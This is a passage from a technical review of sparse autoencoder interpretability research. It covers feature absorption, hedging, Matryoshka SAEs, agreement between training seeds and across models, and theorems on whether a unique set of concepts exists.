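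To check that violations were possible, he applied the same SAE to hidden states it had not trained on. Across layers, the number of violating pairs grew with distance from layer 8. English Wikipedia, which resembles the training text, produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Most of these violations were hierarchies. For example, a latent that is active on French loan words in English text is active on much of French Wikipedia, including every input that activates a latent for words like "as". Nothing in training had discouraged this overlap on French text.

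The result supports the theory, but the pairwise test is lenient. If the "labrador" and "dog" latents are at right angles, the pair passes when "labrador" reaches its average strength at least once while "dog" is off. That average includes the inputs where "labrador" is off, so for a latent active on 1 percent of inputs, the average is only about 1 percent of its usual strength when active. One faint "labrador" activation on a cat would be enough for the pair to pass. The absence of violations therefore rules out strict hierarchies between latents but not approximate ones.

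The test can't show whether GPT-2 has hierarchical concepts, because an SAE will pass if it absorbs hierarchical concepts and also if GPT-2 has only exclusive concepts and the SAE finds them.

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. They also don't account for the encoder, which restricts the strengths a real SAE can produce. He checked them only on pairs and samples of latents.

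### Splitting without end

With an L1 penalty and unlimited width, one optimal dictionary gives every data point its own latent. Dorrell takes this result from earlier work on dictionary learning and gives a simple argument for it. A single "blue square" latent has a lower L1 penalty than "blue" and "square" together. Merging latents reduces the penalty in the same way whenever two with different directions are active on one input, because the sum of their strengths is greater than the length of their combined vector.

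Two hidden states can share a latent, at different strengths, if they lie on the same ray from the constant vector b. Hidden states within a distance λ of b need no latent. The nine coloured shapes therefore need nine latents, and a wider dictionary would be no better. Hidden states from real text rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so the number of latents could keep growing with the amount of text.

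Dorrell also derives a test for when to stop adding latents. A new latent can lower the loss as long as some data point has a reconstruction error longer than λ. In the blue square example, with b = 0, the penalty shrinks "blue" and "square" from 1 to 1 − λ. This leaves an error of λ in each direction, or about 1.41λ in total, so adding a "blue square" latent lowers the loss. Once that latent represents the blue square in place of "blue" and "square", the error is exactly λ, and no further latent helps.

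With this loss, the SAE of unlimited width that Bricken and colleagues imagined could learn a latent for each training data point instead of an idealized set of features, if it were free to choose any activation strengths. Actual dictionaries are far from this limit because they have far fewer latents than data points. An encoder that applies one rule to all inputs may also be unable to pick out single points. The argument doesn't carry over directly to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, although there too a latent not needed for one concept can be used for another. Still, the argument means that continued splitting in wider and wider dictionaries is no evidence that the model's concepts are endlessly divisible.

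### Too few latents, or too few active

Narrow dictionaries distort concepts in a different way, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an SAE with a single latent on two concepts, the second of which occurred only with the first, in a fifth of the inputs containing it. The latent's direction combined the first concept with about a quarter as much of the second, because this reduces the average squared error. An SAE would therefore misrepresent dog and labrador at either width, with one latent for "dog and a bit of labrador" or two latents with absorption.

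Existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were tested for hedging by adding 64 latents, continuing training, and measuring how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above the random level at 65,536 latents.

An L0 that is too low has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built inputs from 50 concepts at right angles, with random correlations between them and an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others mixed concepts. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts.

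A correct dictionary limited to five active latents leaves out most of the concepts in a typical input. A latent can reduce the resulting error by including a little of the concepts that usually occur with its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the true directions had 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct directions with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from those directions.

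Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average overlap between pairs of directions in the dictionary as a guide, because mixing concepts makes latents more alike. In the experiment with 50 concepts, the overlap is lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rises sharply once L0 drops below about 200, and the latents classify known properties best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The one in which "short" absorbed "starts with S" has an L0 of 59, so some of the problems with existing dictionaries may come from setting L0 too low.

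I would not read the figure of 200 as the number of concepts Gemma uses at once.

The overlap curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, so there may be no single correct L0 for the layer. Choosing the L0 with the least overlap also assumes that the model's directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. If Gemma had separate but similar directions for Einstein and Beethoven, a correct dictionary would score worse for including both.

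### When the model does the merging

In all these experiments the hidden states are sums of the listed concepts, so a dictionary that doesn't match the list is wrong by construction. A real language model computes its hidden states from text, and it may merge some concepts itself. If squares in the training text were almost always blue, a network short of dimensions might learn one direction for "blue square" and no separate directions for "blue" and "square". A "blue square" latent would then describe the model correctly, even though colour and shape are separate concepts in the text.

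In discussing hedging, Shi and colleagues review a setting in which networks themselves merge correlated features. They conclude that calling a merged latent an error requires evidence about the model's own representation, which reconstruction doesn't provide. Calling split latents an error requires the same evidence, since a model could have a direction for each breed and none for "dog".

### Matryoshka SAEs

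One response is to change the loss so that broad latents survive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the hidden state on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every level:

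Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Suppose "dog" is among the first 2,048 latents and "labrador" comes later. When "dog" is active on a labrador, the first-level reconstruction has an error of ‖l‖² = 1. Absorption, which leaves "dog" inactive, now raises that error to ‖d + l‖² = 2. The "labrador" latent can't reduce it because the first reconstruction doesn't include that latent.

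On artificial data with a tree of broad and narrow concepts, the nested SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the broad ones. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. The nested SAE needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three, and explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72. Its directions overlapped less, which Bussmann and colleagues take as a sign of less composition.

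Most scores held steady or improved as nested SAEs widened from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Shi and colleagues report that, in a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, widening the dictionary over the same range made absorption worse for every design except the nested one. The nested design also did well on two tests of how cleanly one can remove a concept, but a later audit recommends against using those tests. On one of them, a dictionary with the true directions and exact strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

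Matryoshka SAEs reduce the dependence on width without removing it. *Feature Hedging* shows that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the inner levels are narrow dictionaries. A "dog" latent that has to reconstruct labradors without a separate "labrador" latent will tilt towards "labrador". Adjusting the weight of each level improves the balance but eliminates neither problem. The researcher also has to choose the size of every level, which means five widths in the Gemma experiment instead of one. As Shi and colleagues point out, nesting builds in a hierarchy, so finding broad and narrow latents afterwards doesn't show that the model uses one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the latents can still differ between training runs and between levels of sparsity.

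## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same concepts?

Training an SAE requires choosing a width, a sparsity level, a loss and a random seed. The seed sets the SAE's initial weights, and there is no reason to prefer one seed to another. If a model has a canonical set of concepts and training finds it, two SAEs that differ only in their seeds should learn the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. The SAEs reconstruct the output of one of the model's feedforward networks, which add their results to the hidden state.

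The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first matched the latents of two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one with exactly one in the other and makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold is far above chance. By a rough calculation, the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.17 to a given direction.

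Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. The figure was 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. Paulo and Belrose also found incomplete overlap in two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM. In Pythia, the overlap was similar across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. Longer training increased the overlap, but widening the dictionary or allowing more active latents reduced it.

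When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs from nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description correctly distinguished active from inactive examples about 87 percent of the time. Its assigned partner in the other SAE has a similarity of 0.10 and activates on fragments of words. Latents that appear in more runs have better descriptions on average, but a single run probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find.

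These figures are much lower than the 94 percent that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were narrower and used an L1 penalty. In their own comparison on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima in the loss where training can stop.

### The case for expecting agreement

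Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this pessimism is premature, and that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. Their measure takes the best one-to-one matching between two dictionaries and averages the similarities:

consistency = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are matched directions, n is the number of pairs, and the maximum is over all matchings. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical except for the order, length and sign of their directions.

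They also give a theoretical reason to expect high scores, based on the spark condition. A dictionary meets this condition at sparsity k if no two combinations of at most k latents add up to the same vector. The six colour and shape directions meet it at k = 2, but the nine coloured shapes do not, because "red square" plus "blue circle" equals "red circle" plus "blue square".

They adapt a theorem from earlier work to show that some set of inputs is enough to determine the dictionary. If two dictionaries of the same width meet the spark condition and reconstruct these inputs exactly, with at most k active latents per input, they must be the same up to the order and scale of their latents. For N latents, the set contains k · C(N, k)² inputs, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N latents.

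The theorem is hard to apply to real SAEs. With 16,384 latents, the formula gives about 36 quadrillion inputs even at k = 2, but Song and colleagues trained their SAEs of that width on 500 million tokens. Fewer inputs might be enough, since the theorem doesn't show that all of them are necessary. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem shows how agreement could arise but doesn't predict it for a language model.

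In an artificial test with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, three of them present at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary and ordinary SAEs scored 0.63. By my rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the ordinary SAEs did little better than chance. Random directions score this high because, in eight dimensions, a direction is usually fairly close to at least one of 16 others.

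In the main result on a language model, TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M's hidden states at layer 8 had a similarity score of about 0.80, where chance would give less than 0.2. Latents that are more similar also seem to be closer in meaning. When GPT rated how closely the descriptions of matched latents agreed, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

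The score of 0.80 conflicts less directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent than it seems to, because it is an average. An average of 0.80 could arise if three quarters of the latents had perfect partners and the rest had partners with a similarity of 0.2. Song and colleagues also used SAEs half as wide and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. Their score is therefore closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to the score of a typical pair of SAEs.

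But the two papers disagree about which SAEs are more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs and a close variant the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty. The difference in tuning might explain this, although neither paper tests that. I wouldn't conclude yet that either design is better at returning the same latents.

### What disagreement rules out

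If two training runs produce different dictionaries, at most one dictionary can be the canonical set. The seed experiments are therefore strong evidence that standard training doesn't reliably find a canonical set. They are much weaker evidence that no such set exists, because runs can produce different dictionaries even if one exists.

Song and colleagues show this with 80 true directions, eight of them present at a time, and SAEs with 160 latents. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, so each SAE had found nearly all of them. The score between runs was still only 0.77, because the SAEs had twice as many latents as there were directions, and what the extra latents learned depended on the seed. When the dictionary was too narrow, with 80 latents for 800 true directions, the average similarity to the true directions fell to 0.75 and the score between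 runs to 0.60.

A dictionary of the right overall size can still be too wide for some topics and too narrow for others. In artificial data where some groups of concepts were much more common than others, SAEs allocated a disproportionate share of their latents to the common groups. SAEs trained on Pythia show a similar pattern, with the rarest latents having an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

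Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds to study how often individual latents recur. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable latents. The ratio was chosen to account for how rarely the unstable latents are active. Descriptions of unstable latents mention substrings more than three times as often as descriptions of stable latents do, while stable latents more often correspond to phrases and broader meanings.

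One could therefore treat the stable latents as the canonical set and the rest as noise. Gerasimov and colleagues took a step toward this by pooling latents from several runs and building a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, but the training also made some of the latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions are of some use.

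The unstable latents also aren't random, since their directions span much the same region of hidden-state space from one run to another, even though the individual directions differ. The region's effective dimension is about 60 percent of that of the full space. If this account is right, the runs capture the same information but divide it differently. A canonical set would require a reason to prefer one division over another.

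### When are two latents the same?

All of these counts depend on how we define a match between two latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions. Let latent j have direction dⱼ and strength hⱼ on a given input, and let E be the average over inputs.

- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two directions, cos(dⱼ, dₖ).
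- Activation similarity is E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²]). It is 1 when the strengths are always proportional and 0 when the latents are never active together.
- Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when one removes each latent's contribution. It is high when the removals change the output in the same way on the same inputs.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the model represents how vivid a blue is by the length of a vector along a single direction. Two latents could share that direction, with one active only on faint blues and the other only on vivid blues. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together.

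The opposite can happen if every blue shape in the data is a square and every square is blue. Separate latents for "blue" and "square" would then be active on the same inputs, with proportional strengths, so their activation similarity would be 1. If their decoder directions are at right angles, their decoder similarity is 0.

Causal similarity combines both kinds of information. A small change to the hidden state changes the output by approximately J times that change, where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how sensitive each output is to each number in the hidden state. Removing latent j therefore changes the output by about −hⱼJdⱼ. If J is the same for every input, the strengths and the directions separate when we take the average, which gives

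causal similarity ≈ activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Two latents therefore can't be more similar in their effects than in their activations. Decoder similarity doesn't set the same limit. Latents with perpendicular decoder directions have the same effect whenever they are active if the difference between those directions doesn't affect later layers. Even latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if nothing the directions have in common affects later layers.

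The three similarity measures can give different answers even in an ordinary case like the coloured shapes. If all nine shapes are equally common, the latents for "blue" and "blue square" have a decoder similarity of 0.71 and an activation similarity of 0.58. If later layers preserve lengths and angles, their causal similarity is the product, 0.41. With a threshold of 0.7, the two latents would count as the same by decoder similarity but different by either of the other measures.

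In a real language model, J changes with the input, so the simple product no longer holds. Causal similarity still has an upper limit, but that limit depends on how strongly each latent affects the output on each input. Suvorikova and colleagues don't measure causal similarity in their experiments. Paulo and Belrose matched latents by their weights, so we can't tell from their results how many unmatched latents also differ in their effect on the model's predictions. This matters more if causal influence is also a way to select concepts.

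The choice of similarity measure makes a large difference. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. At a threshold of 0.7, about 1 percent of the latents had a match in another run by decoder similarity, compared with about 30 percent by activation similarity. The small dictionary may explain some of this gap. A quarter of its latents are active on every token, so even unrelated latents are often active together.

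### Matching one latent to several

One-to-one matching also has trouble with splitting. Suppose one run has a latent for "blue", and another has three latents with the same direction, one active on blue circles, one on blue squares and one on blue triangles. At most one of the three can be matched to "blue", although together they are equivalent to it.

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Each latent's share of its dictionary's total weight is proportional to its average squared strength. A transport plan moves this weight from the latents of one dictionary to those of the other, and the less similar two latents are, the further apart they count as being. The chosen plan minimises the total movement, meaning weight times distance, plus a penalty that favours spreading the weight out.

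In the example, if the shapes are equally common, each of the three narrower latents receives a third of the weight of "blue". For absorption, consider the earlier example, in which a fifth of all dogs are labradors. If a dictionary without absorption is compared to one with it and the spreading penalty is negligible, 80 percent of the weight of the full "dog" latent goes to the "dog" latent that does not fire on labradors, and 20 percent goes to the labrador latent. These exact fractions hold only when no other latents receive any of the weight, which is unrealistic for a full dictionary.

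A match can also be lopsided. Two TinyStories latents from different seeds both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, almost 99 percent of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this accounts for only 55 percent of the second's weight. A yes-or-no count of shared latents would not show this asymmetry.

They also compared five seeds at two widths for each of three larger models, GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and TinyStories-33M. In all three, weak latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the disagreement. The strongest latents, with about half of the total weight, accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the disagreement, while the weakest, with about a tenth of the weight, accounted for 28 to 40 percent. This fits the finding that latents with little effect on the reconstruction are less stable. However, the strongest group has at most 16 latents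 in these models, and many of them are active on punctuation and common function words.

Agreement between seeds can also depend on the text. In TinyStories-1M, it was slightly worse on stories about families than on stories about animals, but with ten seeds none of the three larger models showed a clear difference. I would be careful with the individual matches for Pythia, because when Suvorikova and colleagues compared a Pythia SAE with itself, the plan sent less than 30 percent of each latent's weight back to that latent. The penalty spread the rest over other latents.

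### Dictionaries from different language models

SAEs trained with different seeds still describe the same language model. If SAEs for different models also agreed, that might be evidence that the concepts come from something more general than a single model's training run. But we can't simply compare directions across models, because their hidden states have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions.

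Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, first paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations were most correlated with its own. They then tested whether the paired directions were arranged similarly in the two models. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of each model's coordinates that are correlated across the pairs. A score near 1 means the arrangements match closely after a suitable linear transformation.

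Between a middle layer of Pythia 70M and one of Pythia 160M, latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled. Latents for countries scored 0.72 and those for the calendar 0.65. The scores were mostly lower for two generations of Google's Gemma models, where the result for countries could have been due to chance. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, showed weaker agreement. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) followed up this work and also found similarities between models of different sizes.

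These results are better evidence for shared structure than for a shared list of concepts. Lan and colleagues removed pairs of latents that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, or that shared no keyword among their strongest tokens, and this raised the scores considerably. The remaining latents correspond well, but they aren't a representative sample of either dictionary. The main comparisons were also between closely related models that divide text into the same tokens. They refer to "weakly universal" features and say that they do not measure true, atomic features.

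Even perfect agreement between dictionaries would not show whether two language models trained on similar text have the same concepts or their SAEs make the same mistake. For example, any TopK SAE with nine latents and k set to 1 can reconstruct the coloured shapes perfectly only by learning the nine composites, even if the language model builds its hidden states from colour and shape.

Shared initialisation can also make dictionaries agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to earlier reports of matching latents across layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the gains of Archetypal SAEs, a design meant to improve stability, to shared initialisation.

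*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains a single SAE for four language models, after mapping their hidden states into a common space. On the same text, two models share about 24 of their 32 active latents. The overlap is just as high for a fifth model that was not used to train the SAE. So one dictionary can serve several models, which would be surprising if they had nothing in common. But the models share a dictionary by design, so the result can't show that separate training would have found the same one. Peng and colleagues also report agreement across dictionary widths and training data. This is harder to explain by a shared starting point, but it could still arise because the dictionaries are all trained to give sparse descriptions.

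## Could a unique set of concepts exist even though dictionaries disagree?

Two dictionaries may disagree because neither has fully recovered the model's concepts. Peng and colleagues build a theory on this possibility, and it is the strongest case so far for a canonical set. They assume that hidden states are sums over a fixed list of concepts, which they call atoms, and prove that under certain conditions no other list works as well. They then explain why SAEs of different widths would still return different latents.

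### What the theory assumes

The theory starts from the sum formula, written with a matrix and without the constant vector:

h(x) = A z(x)

The matrix A has M columns, each a direction of length 1 that represents one atom. The vector z(x) lists the M strengths, which are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The formula must hold exactly for every input.

The directions must also be well separated. For some fixed γ between 0 and 1,

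‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

The limit is 2K because the difference between two lists with K nonzero strengths each can have up to 2K nonzero entries. Under this condition, different strengths always give clearly different hidden states, so h(x) determines z(x). The condition is a stricter version of the spark condition that Song and colleagues used, and any rival dictionary must also meet it. Even at K = 2, it excludes a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", because the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction minus √2 times the "blue square" direction is zero.

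The theory also requires varied inputs, a condition called richness. Every set of K atoms must occur together, and their strengths must vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting points. For K = 2, every pair of atoms must occur in infinitely many ratios.

The coloured shapes fail this test, but a hypothetical network could instead read captions that each mention two of the six words "red", "green", "blue", "circle", "square" and "triangle". Any two words can occur together, and a caption can stress one word more than the other to any degree. This network has six atoms, with K = 2, and meets the richness condition.

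### Why no other list works as well

Suppose a rival dictionary also reproduces every hidden state exactly. Peng and colleagues' first theorem limits how economical it can be:

| Latents in the rival dictionary | Latents active on its busiest input |
|---|---|
| Fewer than M | At least 2K |
| Exactly M | At least K + 1 |
| More than M | At least K |

A rival dictionary can therefore have a shorter list of latents only if it uses at least twice as many latents on some input. However long its list is, it must use at least K latents on at least one input.

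The captions show how the proof works. Captions about blue and square, in all their different ratios, lie in the plane spanned by those two directions. A rival dictionary that uses two latents per caption has only finitely many pairs of latents, and each pair spans one plane. Any plane other than the blue-square plane meets it in at most a line, and finitely many lines can't contain infinitely many ratios. So some pair of the rival's latents must span the blue-square plane. Another pair must span the blue-triangle plane, and the two planes meet only along the direction for blue. If the rival also has six latents, its planes match the original ones exactly, and the line where these two meet must be the direction of one of its latents. The same argument recovers the other five atoms.

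The factor of two for shorter lists comes from a harder argument about matching latents to atoms, but the "sidewalktree" example illustrates the idea. Someone who has that word but no word for "tree" needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

Hillar and Sommer (2015), among others, had already proved uniqueness among dictionaries with the same M and K. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapted is also of this kind. Peng and colleagues extend the comparison to dictionaries of other sizes, which matters because nobody knows M or K for a language model. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and have published formal proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

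They also prove a stronger limit that holds for almost every choice of the atoms' directions. If hidden states have d dimensions and the true dictionary has M atoms, a rival with M′ latents, where M′ is more than d, must activate at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them on some input. With 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10 percent smaller than the true one would need at least 309 active latents on some input.

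If hidden states are sparse sums of this kind and the inputs are rich, the list of atoms is unique, but none of this proves that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt that hidden states are sparse sums.

### What a dictionary that is too small should find

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct hidden states only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Suppose an SAE with m latents has the right K, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Then it has a latent that closely matches atom i whenever

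pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. If the SAE lacked such a common atom, its error would be larger than the error from leaving out all the rare ones. The proof requires that each atom sometimes occurs without any other given atom, and that strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common. Two dictionaries of different widths should therefore share the common atoms and differ in the rest. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

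- Many latents in a small SAE have a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different texts share the latents for atoms that are common in both.
- Large enough SAEs have latents for both a broad concept and the narrower ones under it.

The guarantee behind these predictions is very weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 32 times wider is guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many. The constant C is a bigger problem, because a rough calculation from the proof puts it above 10²¹ even when K = 2 and the directions are at right angles. No atom could then meet the condition unless T(m) were below 10⁻²¹, which in practice means the dictionary already has room for every atom. The true constant may be far smaller, but the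 theorem as proved guarantees nothing about an SAE of realistic size.

Simulations suggest that SAEs do much better than this. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms present at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct K. Depending on the SAE's width, 94 to 96 percent of its latents had a match in every larger SAE, with matches judged by when the latents were active.

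### Broad concepts that disappear and come back

The third prediction seems to conflict with absorption. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for atoms in families, where each input that contains a parent atom also contains exactly one of its two children.

The proof rules out absorption by assuming that the labrador atom is sometimes much stronger than the dog atom. For "labrador" to absorb "dog", the dog latent's strength has to fall by an amount proportional to the labrador latent's strength. When the labrador atom is much stronger, this would push the dog latent below zero, which the theory doesn't allow. The opposite change is still possible: the dog latent can become stronger on labradors while the labrador latent's direction tilts away from "dog" to compensate. The theorem therefore fixes when each latent is active but not the exact direction of the narrower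 ones.

With too few latents, broad concepts can still disappear. Peng and colleagues give the example of a family with the atoms "pet", "cat" and "dog":

- With one latent to spend on the family, the best choice mostly points along "pet", and it is active on every pet.
- With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". No latent is active on all pets.
- With three latents, each atom can have its own, and "pet" returns.

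They call the mixed latents molecules. On this account, much of the splitting in existing dictionaries comes from the middle stage.

### Do latents persist in wider dictionaries?

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which search systems use to find related texts. For each model, the team trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million of these vectors. The number of active latents, k, rose with the width, from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the two widest.

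For the first prediction, they counted the latents in each SAE whose directions had a match in every larger SAE. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could match at most one other.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Persistent with k = 128, Gemini | Persistent with k = 128, Nemotron | Matched between two seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
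| 512 | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% | 54% |

At a width of 4,096, about 70 percent of the directions persist through five larger dictionaries. If widening an SAE only replaced broad latents with narrower ones, few of these directions would persist. But the theory doesn't predict a particular percentage, so it's hard to say what result would have refuted it. The share is also lower at the other two widths in the table, and mostly lower when the smaller SAE uses k = 128 like the widest ones.

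At a width of 32,768, a latent is nearly as likely to persist in both larger SAEs as to reappear in an SAE of the same width trained from another seed (last column). Most of the turnover at that width could therefore come from variation between training runs rather than the change in width. At a width of 512, a latent is much less likely to persist than to reappear, so widening does replace many latents that are stable between seeds.

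The theory also predicts that common latents persist more often than rare ones. In 80 to 92 percent of comparisons for widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. This agrees with the seed experiments, in which rare latents were also the least stable.

The threshold of 0.7 favours the theory, because "blue" and "blue square" are just similar enough to pass it. If "blue" split into three coloured shapes in a wider dictionary, its direction could still match one of theirs, even though none of the three is active on everything blue. Peng and colleagues therefore also matched latents by the correlation between their activations. For equally common coloured shapes, this correlation is only 0.5 between "blue" and "blue square", so the same split would not count as a match. On this measure, about 60 percent of the Gemini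 latents and 66 percent of the Nemotron latents at a width of 4,096 persisted, so splits that pass as matches can't explain most of the result.

### Do different texts give the same latents?

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions in one SAE had a match in another, depending on the pair. They ran the same comparison with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15 percent of these matched, and the median was 1 percent.

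The five selections overlap. One is the full corpus, and only two of the ten pairs share no datasets. But the principal components came from the same selections and still disagreed, so overlap alone can't explain agreement between selections.

Principal components are a weak baseline, though. They must be perpendicular to one another, and when several of them account for similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely. The comparison shows that SAE directions depend less on the choice of text than principal components do, but this could be true even if the SAE latents were stable mixtures of several concepts.

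### Do broad concepts return?

Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction on three hierarchies: the first letters of words, with two-letter prefixes under single letters; cities, with countries under continents; and living things, from kingdoms down to genera. For each category, they picked the latent that best identified its members and measured its accuracy on held-out examples. Average accuracy was highest at one of the two largest SAE widths for every level of all three hierarchies. No SAE could identify continents reliably unless the text included a question such as "what continent is Lyon in", so the result for continents partly reflects what the question elicits.

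The prefixes also show a broad concept that disappears and comes back. For each prefix, the table gives the share of words that activated the best latent for "starts with a" in the Gemini SAEs.

| Width | k | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, other latents covered most of the missing words. Their directions mixed "a" with a two-letter prefix, as the theory of molecules predicts.

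But k also changed between the middle row and the last. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs a k of 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so the experiment doesn't show that widening the dictionary makes a concept return. They conclude that too low a k may be the main cause of splitting, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to recover broad concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly found that SAEs mix concepts when their L0 is too low.

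In the widest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which a broad latent is usually active whenever a narrower, rarer one is. Some of these pairs form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty can't have a latent that is active only when another is. The two findings are compatible because TopK SAEs have no such penalty, and because the broad latent in each pair only has to be active on most of the narrow one's inputs, not all.

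### How much the tests show about language models

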